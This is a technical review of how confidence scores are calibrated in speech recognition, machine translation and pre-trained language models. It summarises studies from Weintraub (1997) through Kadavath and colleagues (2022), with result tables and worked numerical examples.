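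In *Neural Network Based Measures of Confidence*, Weintraub and colleagues (1997) trained a small network to predict from several features whether a word was correct. They also proposed a score that adds the confidence of each correct word and subtracts the confidence of each wrong one. This penalises confident errors, but the score is not proper, meaning that reporting the true probability does not always give the best expected score. For any word that is more likely to be right than wrong, a confidence of 1 does.

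Many companies that use speech recognition cannot change the recogniser. For them, Yu, Li and Deng (2011), in *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition*, developed post-hoc corrections to its confidence scores, using neural networks and a maximum entropy model. The maximum entropy model, a form of logistic regression, also takes account of which word the recogniser output. *Word Confidence Calibration Using A Maximum Entropy Model With Constraints* reports that such a model, fitted to a small set of labelled words, reduced the mean squared error of the confidence scores by 38%. Many newer recognisers are single neural networks that output text directly, and their softmax probabilities can also be overconfident.

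### When is a translated word correct?

Statistical machine translation, the main approach before neural networks, also searched for the candidate with the highest score. A translation model measured how well the candidate matched the source sentence, and a language model measured how fluent it was. In *Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation*, Ueffing, Macherey and Ney (2003) applied the method from speech recognition to these candidates to mark doubtful words for a human editor.

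A transcript of what the speaker said shows which words a speech recognizer got right. But a sentence usually has many good translations, so in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) tried several definitions of correctness for both words and whole sentences.

*Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2007) compares two definitions of when a translated word is correct, both of which use a human reference translation. The first is based on the word error rate (WER). The translation is aligned with the reference using the fewest possible insertions, deletions and substitutions (a Levenshtein alignment), and a word is correct if it is aligned with the same word in the reference. The second is based on the position-independent error rate (PER), and a word is correct if it occurs anywhere in the reference, as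 long as the translation does not use it more often than the reference does.

If the reference is "we can do that" and the system outputs "we can that do", all four words are correct by PER. By WER, at most one of the last two is correct, because WER matches words in order.

Ueffing and Ney evaluated a system's translations of European Parliament speeches, using two reference translations for each. Compared with the closer reference, 69.8% of the system's words were correct by WER and 76.5% by PER. When a match with either reference was enough, the shares were 76.5% and 81.5%. If the system's mean confidence were 0.76, the same output would be overconfident by the strictest definition (69.8% correct) and underconfident by the most lenient (81.5%).

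### What counts as the same place

Summing over candidates also requires a rule for deciding when two sentences contain the same word in the same place. If the rule compares words by their exact position, "meet me at nine" and "please meet me at nine" have no words in common, because "please" shifts every later word by one.

Ueffing and colleagues illustrate the problem with four translations of the German question "was hast du gesagt?":

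- what did you say ?
- what have you said ?
- what did you just say ?
- what you did say .

Suppose the four translations have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The question mark is the fifth item in the first two, so its posterior at that position is 0.7. In the third, the word "just" moves the question mark to sixth place, so it isn't counted. Matching items by the source word or mark they translate would count all three question marks and give a posterior of 0.9.

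In 2003, the rule based on the source sentence usually worked better than the fixed position, which was sometimes no better than the baseline. For translation from English to Catalan, the source-based rule reduced the confidence error rate from the baseline of 19.2% to 17.0%, while the fixed position reduced it only to 19.0%.

Ueffing and Ney tested three more rules in 2007. One adds up the posteriors for all positions up to three places away. Another uses the Levenshtein alignment between the chosen translation and each candidate. The third ignores position and counts only candidates that contain the word often enough, so for the second "the" in a translation, it counts candidates with at least two.

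The table shows the results for technical manuals translated from French to English.

| Confidence measure | WER: tagging errors | WER: AUROC | PER: tagging errors | PER: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.2% | – | 34.2% | – |
| Fixed position | 39.7% | 0.66 | 33.3% | 0.66 |
| Within three positions | 31.6% | 0.71 | 28.3% | 0.73 |
| Levenshtein alignment | 31.3% | 0.73 | 28.1% | 0.75 |
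| Word count | 31.9% | 0.72 | 27.0% | 0.77 |
| Phrase table | 30.6% | 0.74 | 27.4% | 0.74 |

Every rule in the table except the last one sums over the 10,000 best candidates. The last rule instead looks up every phrase of the source sentence in a table of phrase translations and adds up the scores of the translations that contain the word. It uses no candidates, so it also works for systems that output no probabilities. On Spanish manuals translated by Systran, a commercial system that did not use statistics, it cut tagging errors from 43.7% to 17.3%.

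The phrase table worked less well on the parliamentary speeches, which cover far more topics than printer manuals. On the speeches, the best confidence score was the one whose sum counted the same event as the test of correctness. For correctness by WER, the Levenshtein rule had an AUROC of 0.75 and the word count had 0.71. For correctness by PER, the Levenshtein rule had 0.74 and the word count had 0.78.

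### Scaling and missing candidates in translation

In 2003, the probabilities from candidate lists were of little use. For translation from Catalan to English, the baseline confidence error rate was 16.7%, and posteriors with a Levenshtein alignment did not change it. A cruder measure, based only on the rank of each candidate that contained the word, reduced it to 15.5%.

A likely reason is that a few candidates dominated the sums, since extreme probabilities do not affect ranks. Ueffing and colleagues had adjusted only the weight of the language model. In 2007, Ueffing and Ney raised the probability of the whole sentence to a power and tuned the power to improve the word confidences. The Levenshtein posteriors then cut tagging errors by about a quarter on the French manuals. The translation system was also better and the lists were ten times longer, so the scaling may explain only part of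 the improvement.

Scaling cannot help if the right words are missing from all the candidates. Ueffing and colleagues looked for the path in each word graph that was closest to the reference translation. On manuals translated from English to German, even these paths had a word error rate of 53.2%, compared with 69.3% for the system's output. Some of the differences from the reference are acceptable translations, but many posteriors near 1 probably came from graphs without a correct alternative.

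Ueffing and Ney described a word's posterior as the probability that the word is correct, but evaluated it only by tagging errors and AUROC, so its calibration is unknown.

Word confidences could still improve translations. Ueffing and Ney multiplied the confidences of all the words in each candidate translation, using the phrase table measure, and added the result to the scores for choosing the final one. This raised the BLEU score on the parliamentary speeches from 45.5 to 46.5. In a stronger system that already used three other extra scores, it raised BLEU from 46.6 to 47.2.

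Weighted combinations of three confidence measures also reduced tagging errors on the French manuals, from 30.6% to 29.5% by WER. Blatz and colleagues used neural networks and naive Bayes to combine many features, and according to Ueffing and Ney, word posteriors were the best single features.

Reliable confidence scores for individual words do not necessarily identify good sentences. Quirk (2004) points out that one badly translated word may be a poor guide to the quality of the whole translation, and he trained models to predict the quality of whole sentences instead. He found that training on a small number of human quality ratings worked better than training on a large number of automatic ones.

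### Choosing which event to calibrate

Two papers from 2015 treat choosing which events to check for calibration as a general problem for any model whose output has several parts. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, tested whether the probabilities of chosen parts of the output match how often those parts are correct. For a program that labels each word with its part of speech, the event could be that a given word is a noun, or that two neighbouring words are an adjective and a noun. The forward-backward algorithm gives the probability of either event.

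Nguyen and O'Connor compared two models that were widely used before neural networks. A hidden Markov model describes how tags follow one another and how each tag produces words. A conditional random field directly models the tags given the words. They gave the conditional random field less training data so that both models tagged about 88.7% of words correctly.

The two models were equally accurate, but on single tags the hidden Markov model was very underconfident and the conditional random field was overconfident. The conditional random field had the lower calibration error overall and for 39 of the 47 tags. It was also better calibrated on most of the 100 most common tag pairs, but the hidden Markov model was better on 29 of them, so the better-calibrated model depended on which tags or pairs a user cared about.

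*Calibrated Structured Prediction* (Kuleshov and Liang, 2015) defines calibration over a set of events that the user chooses for each input. If a program reads a handwritten word as "land", the events might be that the whole word is right, that the first letter is "l", that the second is "a", and so on. The confidences are calibrated if, among all the chosen events with confidence p, a share p are true.

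Their correction turns each event into a yes-or-no case with a few features, such as the gap between the two best readings. A simple model then estimates from held-out words how often such events are true. This model can be a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour method, which averages over the most similar held-out cases.

On a set of handwritten words, the original program read 84% of the letters but only 45% of the words correctly. With all the features, the correction reduced the squared error of the confidences by 64% for letters and 81% for words. The best features depended on the event. For whole words, the word's length and whether it was in the dictionary alone reduced the error by 80%, while the gap between the two best readings reduced it by 38%.

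A model can be calibrated over a set of events without being calibrated for each kind of event in it. In Kuleshov and Liang's example, the first of an output's two positions is 1 in half of all cases, and the second is always 1. A model that gives both positions a 0.75 probability of being 1 is perfectly calibrated over the two together, but its probability is too high for the first and too low for the second.

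A speech recogniser's confidences can be calibrated across all words but too high for one kind of word. Suppose a recogniser gives every word a confidence of 0.9. Ordinary words make up 80% of the text and are right 95% of the time, while names make up the other 20% and are right 70% of the time. Overall, 90% of the words are right, so the confidences are calibrated. But they are 20 points too high for names, which is a problem for a timetable service that mainly needs the name of the station.

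## Token probabilities in neural machine translation

Statistical translation systems needed thousands of candidate sentences to estimate confidence in a single word. A neural translator, like any language model, computes a probability for each token as it generates a translation.

This probability depends on the tokens already produced, so it differs from the word posterior of the older systems. Suppose a translator outputs "New" with a probability of 0.3 and then "York" with a probability of 0.99. The 0.99 means only that "York" is very likely to follow "New". If no other beginning leads to "York", the posterior of "York" is 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30.

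Computing the posterior in general would require summing over all possible beginnings. Word graphs made this feasible for older models because those models looked back only a few words, so many sentences could share an edge. Neural translators drop such independence assumptions, so a change in the first word can affect every later probability, as the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe.

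Uncertainty about individual tokens also accumulates over a sentence. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a translation of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.77 and one of 50 tokens has 0.08, although the geometric mean is 0.95 for both. If the token probabilities are calibrated, the longer translation is much more likely to differ somewhere from what a human translator would write.

### Why wider search gave worse translations

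A good translation can have a very low probability because there are many good translations. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 random translations of each sentence from an English-to-French network. Together, these covered only 24.9% of the total probability. Yet when professional translators compared the network's beam search output with a human translation, they preferred the network's in 46% of cases and the human one in 42%.

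Beam search with a beam size of 200, which keeps 200 partial translations at each step, found translations that together covered 22.4% of the probability. Ott and colleagues checked how often the human translation was among these 200. The rate closely matched the translations' total probability, so the network was well calibrated for the set as a whole.

The network was less accurate within the set, where it spread probability over too many variants. Two random translations from the network averaged a BLEU score of 28.6 when compared with each other, while two human translations of the same sentence averaged 44.5.

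A larger beam finds more probable translations, but BLEU often falls as the beam grows. Ott and colleagues traced much of this drop to errors in the training data. In 1% to 2% of the training pairs, the "translation" was mostly a copy of the source sentence. The network gave a low probability to starting a copy, but after about three copied tokens it was almost certain to continue.

Suppose the first token of a copy of the source sentence has a probability of 0.02 and each of the next 24 has 0.99. The whole copy has a probability of 0.016, while a proper translation of 25 tokens with 0.8 each has a probability of only 0.004. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first step, but a wide one keeps it long enough for its probability to exceed the translation's.

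To test this explanation, Ott and colleagues replaced some of the translations in clean training data with copies of the source sentences. Replacing 1% of them lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam size of 20. Filtering the original training data and rejecting outputs that overlapped too much with the source removed most of the loss from wide beams.

Even a perfectly calibrated network could output copies. If 2% of the training targets are copies and the other 98% are divided evenly among a thousand good translations, each good translation has a probability of about 0.1%. The copy is then the most probable single output, although a random draw from the network would be a good translation 98% of the time.

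### The empty translation

Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so Stahlberg and Byrne developed an exact search. It starts from the probability of the beam search result. Each added token lowers the probability of a partial translation, so the search can discard any that is already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. The search is too slow for everyday use, but it found the most probable output for all 2,169 sentences of an English-to-German test set.

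| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable output | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was an empty translation, containing only the end-of-sentence token. A larger Transformer still had this problem with 25.8% of the sentences.

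This happens because a translation's probability shrinks with its length. Suppose the network gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the first step, and each token of a proper translation has a probability of 0.85. A translation of 20 tokens then has a probability of 0.039, well above that of the empty translation, but one of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.0003, which is below it. In the experiment, the most probable output was empty for nearly all source sentences longer than 40 tokens.

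Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out very short outputs by requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence, but many were still less than half as long as the source.

Ranking translations by the geometric mean of their token probabilities removed the bias toward short outputs. On the roughly half of the test set where exact search with this ranking was feasible, the ranking raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Ordinary beam search, without this correction, scored 37.0, so the translation with the highest geometric mean is not necessarily the best one.

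### Calibration over the whole vocabulary

ECE in its usual form would not detect a small error in the probability of the end token, because it considers only the most probable token at each step. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, therefore used a weighted version that includes every token in the vocabulary:

weighted ECE = (1/L) × Σ_b | Σ p × (c − p) |

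Here L is the number of positions in the test translations. The inner sum covers every token, at every position, whose probability p falls into bin b, and c is 1 if the token is the one in the reference translation and 0 if not. Suppose a network always gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tokens are correct 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The ordinary ECE is 0. The weighted ECE multiplies each token's error by its probability, so tokens with tiny probabilities add little, and the total here is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.08.

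Kumar and Sarawagi measured token calibration in six publicly available translation models, five recurrent networks and one Transformer. At each position, they gave the model the preceding tokens of the reference translation and compared its probabilities with the next reference token. The weighted ECE ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%. The recurrent networks were overconfident, and the Transformer, which used label smoothing, was slightly underconfident.

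The end token was calibrated much worse than other tokens. When one English-to-German network gave it a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the reference translation ended there only 60% of the time. The recurrent networks gave the end token too much probability, and the Transformer gave it too little.

A second weakness was in attention, the weights that determine how much each source word contributes to the next token. Weights spread over many source words may indicate uncertainty about what to translate next, but this information is lost when the network takes the weighted average. For English to Vietnamese, the ECE was 13.0% where attention was spread out and 9.0% where it was concentrated. One German-to-English network showed the opposite pattern over all its predictions, though not among its most confident ones.

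These results do not apply to every translation model. Kumar and Sarawagi also tested a convolutional English-to-French network similar to the one in the 2018 study and found it well calibrated, as that study had. They could not explain the difference.

### A temperature for each token

Kumar and Sarawagi's correction first lowers the logit of the end token if the network has not yet covered enough of the source sentence. Coverage, c, is the share of source tokens that have received more than a set amount of attention so far. The correction adds this term to the end token's logit:

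ln σ(w_1 × (c − w_2))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and w_1 and w_2 are fitted numbers. With w_1 = 10 and w_2 = 0.8, for example, the term is −5.0 at a coverage of 0.3 and −0.1 at full coverage. The term therefore makes the end token about 150 times less likely relative to other tokens when most of the source is untranslated.

Two very small networks then compute a temperature for each token, one from the spread of the attention and the other from the token's logit. Kumar and Sarawagi fitted the whole correction by minimizing NLL on a mixture of training and development sentences.

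Applying a single temperature never changes a classifier's prediction, but it can change a translation. Kumar and Sarawagi give an example in which the correct output is "That's awesome". The network gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, then gives "awesome" 0.6 after "That's" and "ok" 0.91 after "It's". "It's ok" therefore has the higher total probability, 0.364 against 0.360. If the first two probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, "That's awesome" would be more probable, at 0.42 against 0.27, although "That's" is the more probable first token in both cases.

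The table compares the correction with an ordinary single temperature.

| Network | ECE before | ECE, single | ECE, adaptive | BLEU before | BLEU, single | BLEU, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 9.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 26.2 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| English–German, 4 layers | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 26.8 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| English–German, 8 layers | 5.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 27.6 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
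| German–English, GNMT | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| German–English, simpler | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 28.8 | 28.7 | 29.0 |
| English–German, Transformer | 2.9% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

The two methods reduced the ECE of the five recurrent networks by similar amounts. But the single temperature lowered BLEU slightly in four of them, while the adaptive one raised it in three. Lower calibration error therefore doesn't guarantee better translations. It seems to matter which tokens the correction affects.

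The adaptive correction also reduced the loss from wide beams in five of the six networks. For the Transformer, increasing the beam size from 4 to 12 lowered BLEU by 1.2 points before the correction and by 0.4 afterwards. This is weaker evidence than the table, because the test used development data that had also helped fit the correction.

### Reference beginnings and the model's own output

When a translation model is in use, it has no reference translation, so it predicts each token from its own earlier tokens, which may be wrong. In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) measured how this affects the calibration of an English-to-German Transformer. Its ECE was 1.39% when it was given the earlier tokens of the reference translation and 15.83% when it continued from its own output, mostly because of overconfidence.

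They attribute the difference to exposure bias. The network is trained to continue only correct partial translations, so after it makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike any it was trained on.

However, the two measurements also define correctness differently. When the network is given the beginning of the reference translation, a token is correct if it matches the next reference token. For the network's own output, Wang and colleagues aligned the whole translation with the reference using the fewest edits and counted the matching tokens as correct, so a good translation in different words counts as partly wrong.

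This can make even a perfect network look overconfident. Suppose half of all human translators translate a phrase as "my pleasure" and the other half as "you're welcome", and each word is one token. A perfect network gives "my" and "you're" a probability of 0.5 each, then gives the matching second word a probability of 1. When the network is given the beginning of each reference translation, its ECE is 0. When it generates "my pleasure" itself, both words match a randomly chosen reference only half the time. The first word's confidence of 0.5 is right, but the second word's confidence of 1 is 0.5 too high, so the ECE is 0.25. Exposure bias doesn't cause this error, because the network makes no mistakes.

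It is therefore unclear from the comparison how much of the 15.83% comes from exposure bias. But the comparison shows that users can't rely on an ECE measured with reference beginnings to judge how often the words of a finished translation will match a reference.

Wang and colleagues also varied the training of English-to-German Transformers and measured calibration on their own output.

| Training | BLEU | ECE | Overestimated tokens | Underestimated tokens |
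|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label smoothing or dropout | 23.0 | 25.5% | 58.3% | 9.6% |
| Label smoothing | 24.5 | 15.0% | 42.3% | 17.3% |
| Dropout | 27.5 | 20.8% | 52.3% | 10.1% |
| Both | 27.7 | 14.3% | 39.7% | 14.1% |
| Graduated smoothing and dropout | 27.8 | 5.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |

Their own method, graduated smoothing, first uses one network to estimate the confidence of every training token. A second network then trains with smoothing of 0.3 for tokens with a confidence above 0.7, none for those below 0.3, and the usual 0.1 for the rest. This method cut the ECE by almost two thirds but more than doubled the share of underestimated tokens.

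Larger networks translated better but were often worse calibrated. Doubling the width of both the encoder (which reads the source) and the decoder (which produces the translation) raised the ECE from 14.3% to 16.1%. Deepening only the encoder left the ECE at 14.3% and gave a BLEU score of 29.1, the highest of the sizes compared.

Miscalibration was most common among rare tokens, word fragments, nouns and verbs. These often carry the meaning of a sentence, so token probabilities are less reliable for the words that matter most to a reader.

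### Predicting translation quality without references

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help to find bad translations. Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation, usually with a separate model trained on human ratings. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the translation model's own probabilities could replace that separate model. Professional translators rated machine translations of Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs on a scale from 0 to 100.

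The simplest score was the average log-probability of the tokens. A second score averaged this value over 30 passes with Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives each score's correlation with the human ratings on 1,000 test sentences per language pair. The last column shows the correlation for a quality estimation model trained on 7,000 rated translations per pair.

| Language pair | Mean rating | One pass | 30 dropout passes | Trained model |
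|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 84.8 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| English–Chinese | 67.0 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Romanian–English | 68.8 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Estonian–English | 64.4 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Sinhala–English | 51.4 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Nepali–English | 37.7 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The dropout score came close to the trained model for most language pairs, even though it used no rated examples. All the scores did badly on English to German, where most translations were good and there was little variation in quality to predict.

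An average over tokens can hide a few words with very low probabilities. Two translations from Estonian had geometric mean token probabilities of 0.61 and 0.62, but their human ratings were 62 and 1. The translation rated 1 had very high probabilities for common function words and low ones for the words that carried the meaning. For four of the six language pairs, the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities or the average entropy of the softmax outputs predicted quality significantly better than the plain average.

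Dropout can also produce a new translation with each pass, and bad translations tend to vary more. The network turned an Estonian sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika into one about "a silver thread and candle". With dropout, one version mentioned a silver bullet and another a coffin. For a sentence it translated well, the versions differed only in small word choices, such as "gap" or "split". The average similarity between versions was the best predictor of translation quality for Sinhala and Nepali, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.60.

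Fomicheva and colleagues found two situations in which the ordinary probabilities became less useful. The average log-probability was almost the same on Estonian sentences similar to the training data (−0.440) as on unfamiliar ones (−0.445), while the dropout score fell from −0.592 to −0.685. When they trained an Estonian network for up to 60 epochs, translation quality levelled off but its correlation with the probabilities declined. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image classifiers.

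Fomicheva and colleagues take the gains from dropout as a sign that the ordinary probabilities are poorly calibrated. But correlation, like AUROC, cannot establish this, because it measures how well the scores track quality, not whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being correct.

The correlations describe translation networks from 2020 and may differ for the large language models that people now also use for translation. A token's probability in these models still depends on wording as well as content, a difficulty that Nakkiran and colleagues pointed out in 2025.

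### Ensembles of translators

Engineers can combine several translation networks in two ways. They can average the networks' probabilities for each token and multiply the averages, or multiply the token probabilities within each network and average the products. Suppose one network assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token of a two-token translation, and another assigns 0.1 to each. Averaging by token gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Averaging whole translations gives (0.81 + 0.01) / 2, or 0.41.

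The second method is the correct average if each network is treated as one possible model of the whole sentence. But Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, found that averaging by token worked slightly better. With ten English-to-German Transformers, it gave a BLEU score of 30.1, compared with 29.9 for averaging whole translations and 28.8 for single networks. They suspect that averaging by token suits beam search better because beam search also works token by token.

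They then used the ensemble's probabilities to find bad translations. Starting with the least certain translations, they replaced each one with its reference and measured how quickly the BLEU score rose. On their scale, 0% is no better than a random order and 100% is the best possible order. The ensemble's length-normalised log-probability scored 46% for English to German and 39% for English to French. In speech recognition, the same kind of score reached 66% to 72% on audiobook recordings. Part of the difference comes from the test, since a good translation can have a low BLEU score if it uses different words from the reference.

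Disagreement between the networks was less useful for this purpose, with at most 29% for German and 32% for French. It was more useful for detecting unfamiliar input. Malinin and Gales measure disagreement by comparing the ensemble's probability for an output with each network's own:

disagreement = average over networks of ln(p_ensemble / p_network), divided by the number of tokens

If two networks give a single token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ensemble gives it 0.5 and the disagreement is 0.51. If both give it 0.5, the disagreement is 0. The full measure averages this value over the five translations in the beam, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

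The table shows the AUROC for telling unfamiliar input from ordinary English news. "Low probability" uses the ensemble's length-normalised log-probability, averaged over the same five translations.

| Input to the English–German ensemble | Low probability | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| English with the words in random order | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.22 | 0.80 |
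| German | 0.35 | 0.89 |

Values below 0.5 mean that the ensemble was usually more confident on the foreign text than on English. It copied much of this text into its output and gave the copies high probability, the same behaviour that Ott and colleagues had traced to copies in the training data. The networks still gave the copies different enough probabilities that the disagreement measure could detect most of the foreign text.

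## Answer probabilities of pre-trained language models

A translation has many acceptable wordings, so its token probabilities are hard to interpret as confidence. This is less of a problem when the answer is a label, an option letter or a short phrase, because a few token probabilities then cover every answer the test allows.

Suppose a multiple-choice question ends with "Answer:", and a language model gives the next token a log-probability of −0.4 for A, −1.6 for B, −3.0 for C and −4.5 for D. Exponentiating these values gives 0.670, 0.202, 0.050 and 0.011. They sum to 0.933, because the model gives the other 0.067 to tokens that are not option letters. Dividing each value by 0.933 gives 0.72, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.01, so the model's answer is A, with a confidence of 0.72. In general,

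confidence in option i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

where ℓ_i is the log-probability of letter i and the sum covers only the option letters.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, used this calculation for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens for GPT-4o, so the researchers gave any letter outside the top five a probability of zero. This hardly affects the ECE, but the NLL would be infinite whenever the correct letter was missing.

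Renormalising can also hide that the model was likely to write something else. If the four letters have a total probability of 0.01 and A has 0.008, the renormalised confidence in A is 0.8, even though the model would begin its reply with one of the letters only 1% of the time.

### Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa

BERT and RoBERTa are Transformers with about 110 million parameters, pre-trained on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning trains them further on labelled examples of one task, which turns them into ordinary classifiers with a softmax output.

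Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned both models on three tasks and tested them on data from the same source as the training data and from a new source. The first task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the new data came from other genres of text. The second was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same, with pairs of tweets as new data. The third was to choose the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, and its new data, HellaSWAG, exploit known weaknesses of pre-trained models. For comparison, they tested ESIM, a smaller network without this kind of pre-training. The table gives the ECE.

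| Model | Inference, same source | Inference, new | Paraphrase, same source | Paraphrase, new | Continuation, same source | Continuation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 1.3% | 12.8% | 3.7% | 8.4% | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| BERT | 2.5% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| RoBERTa | 1.9% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| RoBERTa, temperature | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 11.2% |
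| RoBERTa, label smoothing | 6.4% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 2.1% |

On data from the same source, both pre-trained models were well calibrated without any correction, although they have more than twenty times as many parameters as ESIM. The 2017 finding that larger networks are worse calibrated therefore did not hold for them.

Temperature scaling, fitted on data from the same source as the training data, helped much less on the tweets and HellaSWAG. RoBERTa's fitted temperature for the continuation task was 1.10, but the best temperature for HellaSWAG would have been 2.77. Label smoothing greatly reduced ECE on HellaSWAG but increased it on data from the training source. RoBERTa's accuracy was 82% on the original continuation task and 42% on HellaSWAG, so lowering confidence everywhere improves calibration on HellaSWAG but worsens it on the original task. An engineer would have to know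 about this drop in accuracy in advance to choose the right method.

### Question answering with T5, BART and GPT-2

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested models that write their answers as text. They multiplied the token probabilities of each candidate answer and divided the product by the sum of the products for all candidates. The candidates were the options for multiple-choice questions and, for questions about a passage, five phrases from the passage to which the model assigned high probability.

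Their main model was UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 that its developers had fine-tuned on many sets of questions. It often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00.

Jiang and colleagues tried five corrections:

- further fine-tuning that raises the score of the right option above the scores of the others by a fixed margin
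- temperature scaling
- decision trees that estimate confidence from the original probability, the spread over the candidates, how unusual the question text is, and the lengths of the question and answer
- paraphrasing each option by translating it into German and back, then adding up the probabilities of the versions
- adding the opening sentences of a relevant Wikipedia article to the question.

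Paraphrasing addresses the dependence on wording. In one example, the correct option "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94.

The next table gives the ECE for the 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA. The corrections from temperature scaling onwards were applied to the margin-trained model. "Harder questions" come from a test on which the model was right only 44% of the time.

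| Method | Multiple choice | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| Margin training | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| + temperature | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| + decision trees | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| + paraphrases | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| + Wikipedia text | 5.1% | 13.0% |
| + temperature, paraphrases and Wikipedia | 4.4% | 7.9% |

These values are not directly comparable with those for BERT, because Jiang and colleagues binned every candidate answer, not just the most probable one. On questions about passages, the best method lowered the ECE only from 11.4% to 10.3%. They suspect that automatically chosen phrases are harder to calibrate than options written by people.

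BART and GPT-2, two smaller models fine-tuned in the same way, had ECEs of 16.6% and 24.3% on the multiple-choice questions. Margin training and temperature scaling reduced these to 6.4% and 6.7%. The combined correction was slightly too strong for UnifiedQA, because the temperature fitted on one group of question sets was 1.35, while the best value for the test sets was 1.13.

The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA was more accurate than the smaller one and had a lower ECE before correction (6.7% versus 9.5%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger size did not harm calibration because the training text was plentiful, whereas CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images.

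### Model size and question format

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found much better calibration without any correction in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before post-training. The questions came from large collections such as BIG-bench and MMLU, which cover dozens of subjects.

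The result depended on the format. The prompt listed all the options with letters, and the model answered with a letter. In this format the largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles that were difficult for it, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples.

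According to Kadavath and colleagues, this format prevents the model from dividing its probability among different wordings, as it can with free-text answers, and removes the effect of answer length because each option is a single token. Jiang and colleagues had also shown their models the options, but scored the words of each option instead of a letter. Their models were also smaller and fine-tuned, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the use of letters.

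The effect of model size on calibration may depend on the answer format. When Nakkiran and colleagues grouped the free-text answers of base models by meaning, models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as larger ones.

### P(True), a second question about the answer

For answers that the model writes itself, Kadavath and colleagues turned the check into a question with two options:

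1. Draw an answer from the model at a temperature of 1.
2. Show the model the question again with this answer as a proposal, and ask whether the proposal is (A) true or (B) false.
3. Take the probability of A, renormalised over A and B, as the confidence. They call it P(True).

However an answer is worded, the model judges it true or false with the same two tokens, so P(True) can be a probability of correctness even when the probability of the original wording is not.

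They first tried the question on answers taken from multiple-choice tests, one right and one wrong for each test question. The largest model was well calibrated on these, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It had more difficulty judging its own answers. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) for these answers was mostly close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples it became reasonably well calibrated, but its AUROC improved less, so the examples mainly corrected the scale of the confidence.

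Models may have trouble judging their own answers because their wrong answers are ones they rate as plausible. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Showing a model five of its own answers to the same question before asking it to judge one of them also helped, especially with short answers. In all the tasks, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers overall.

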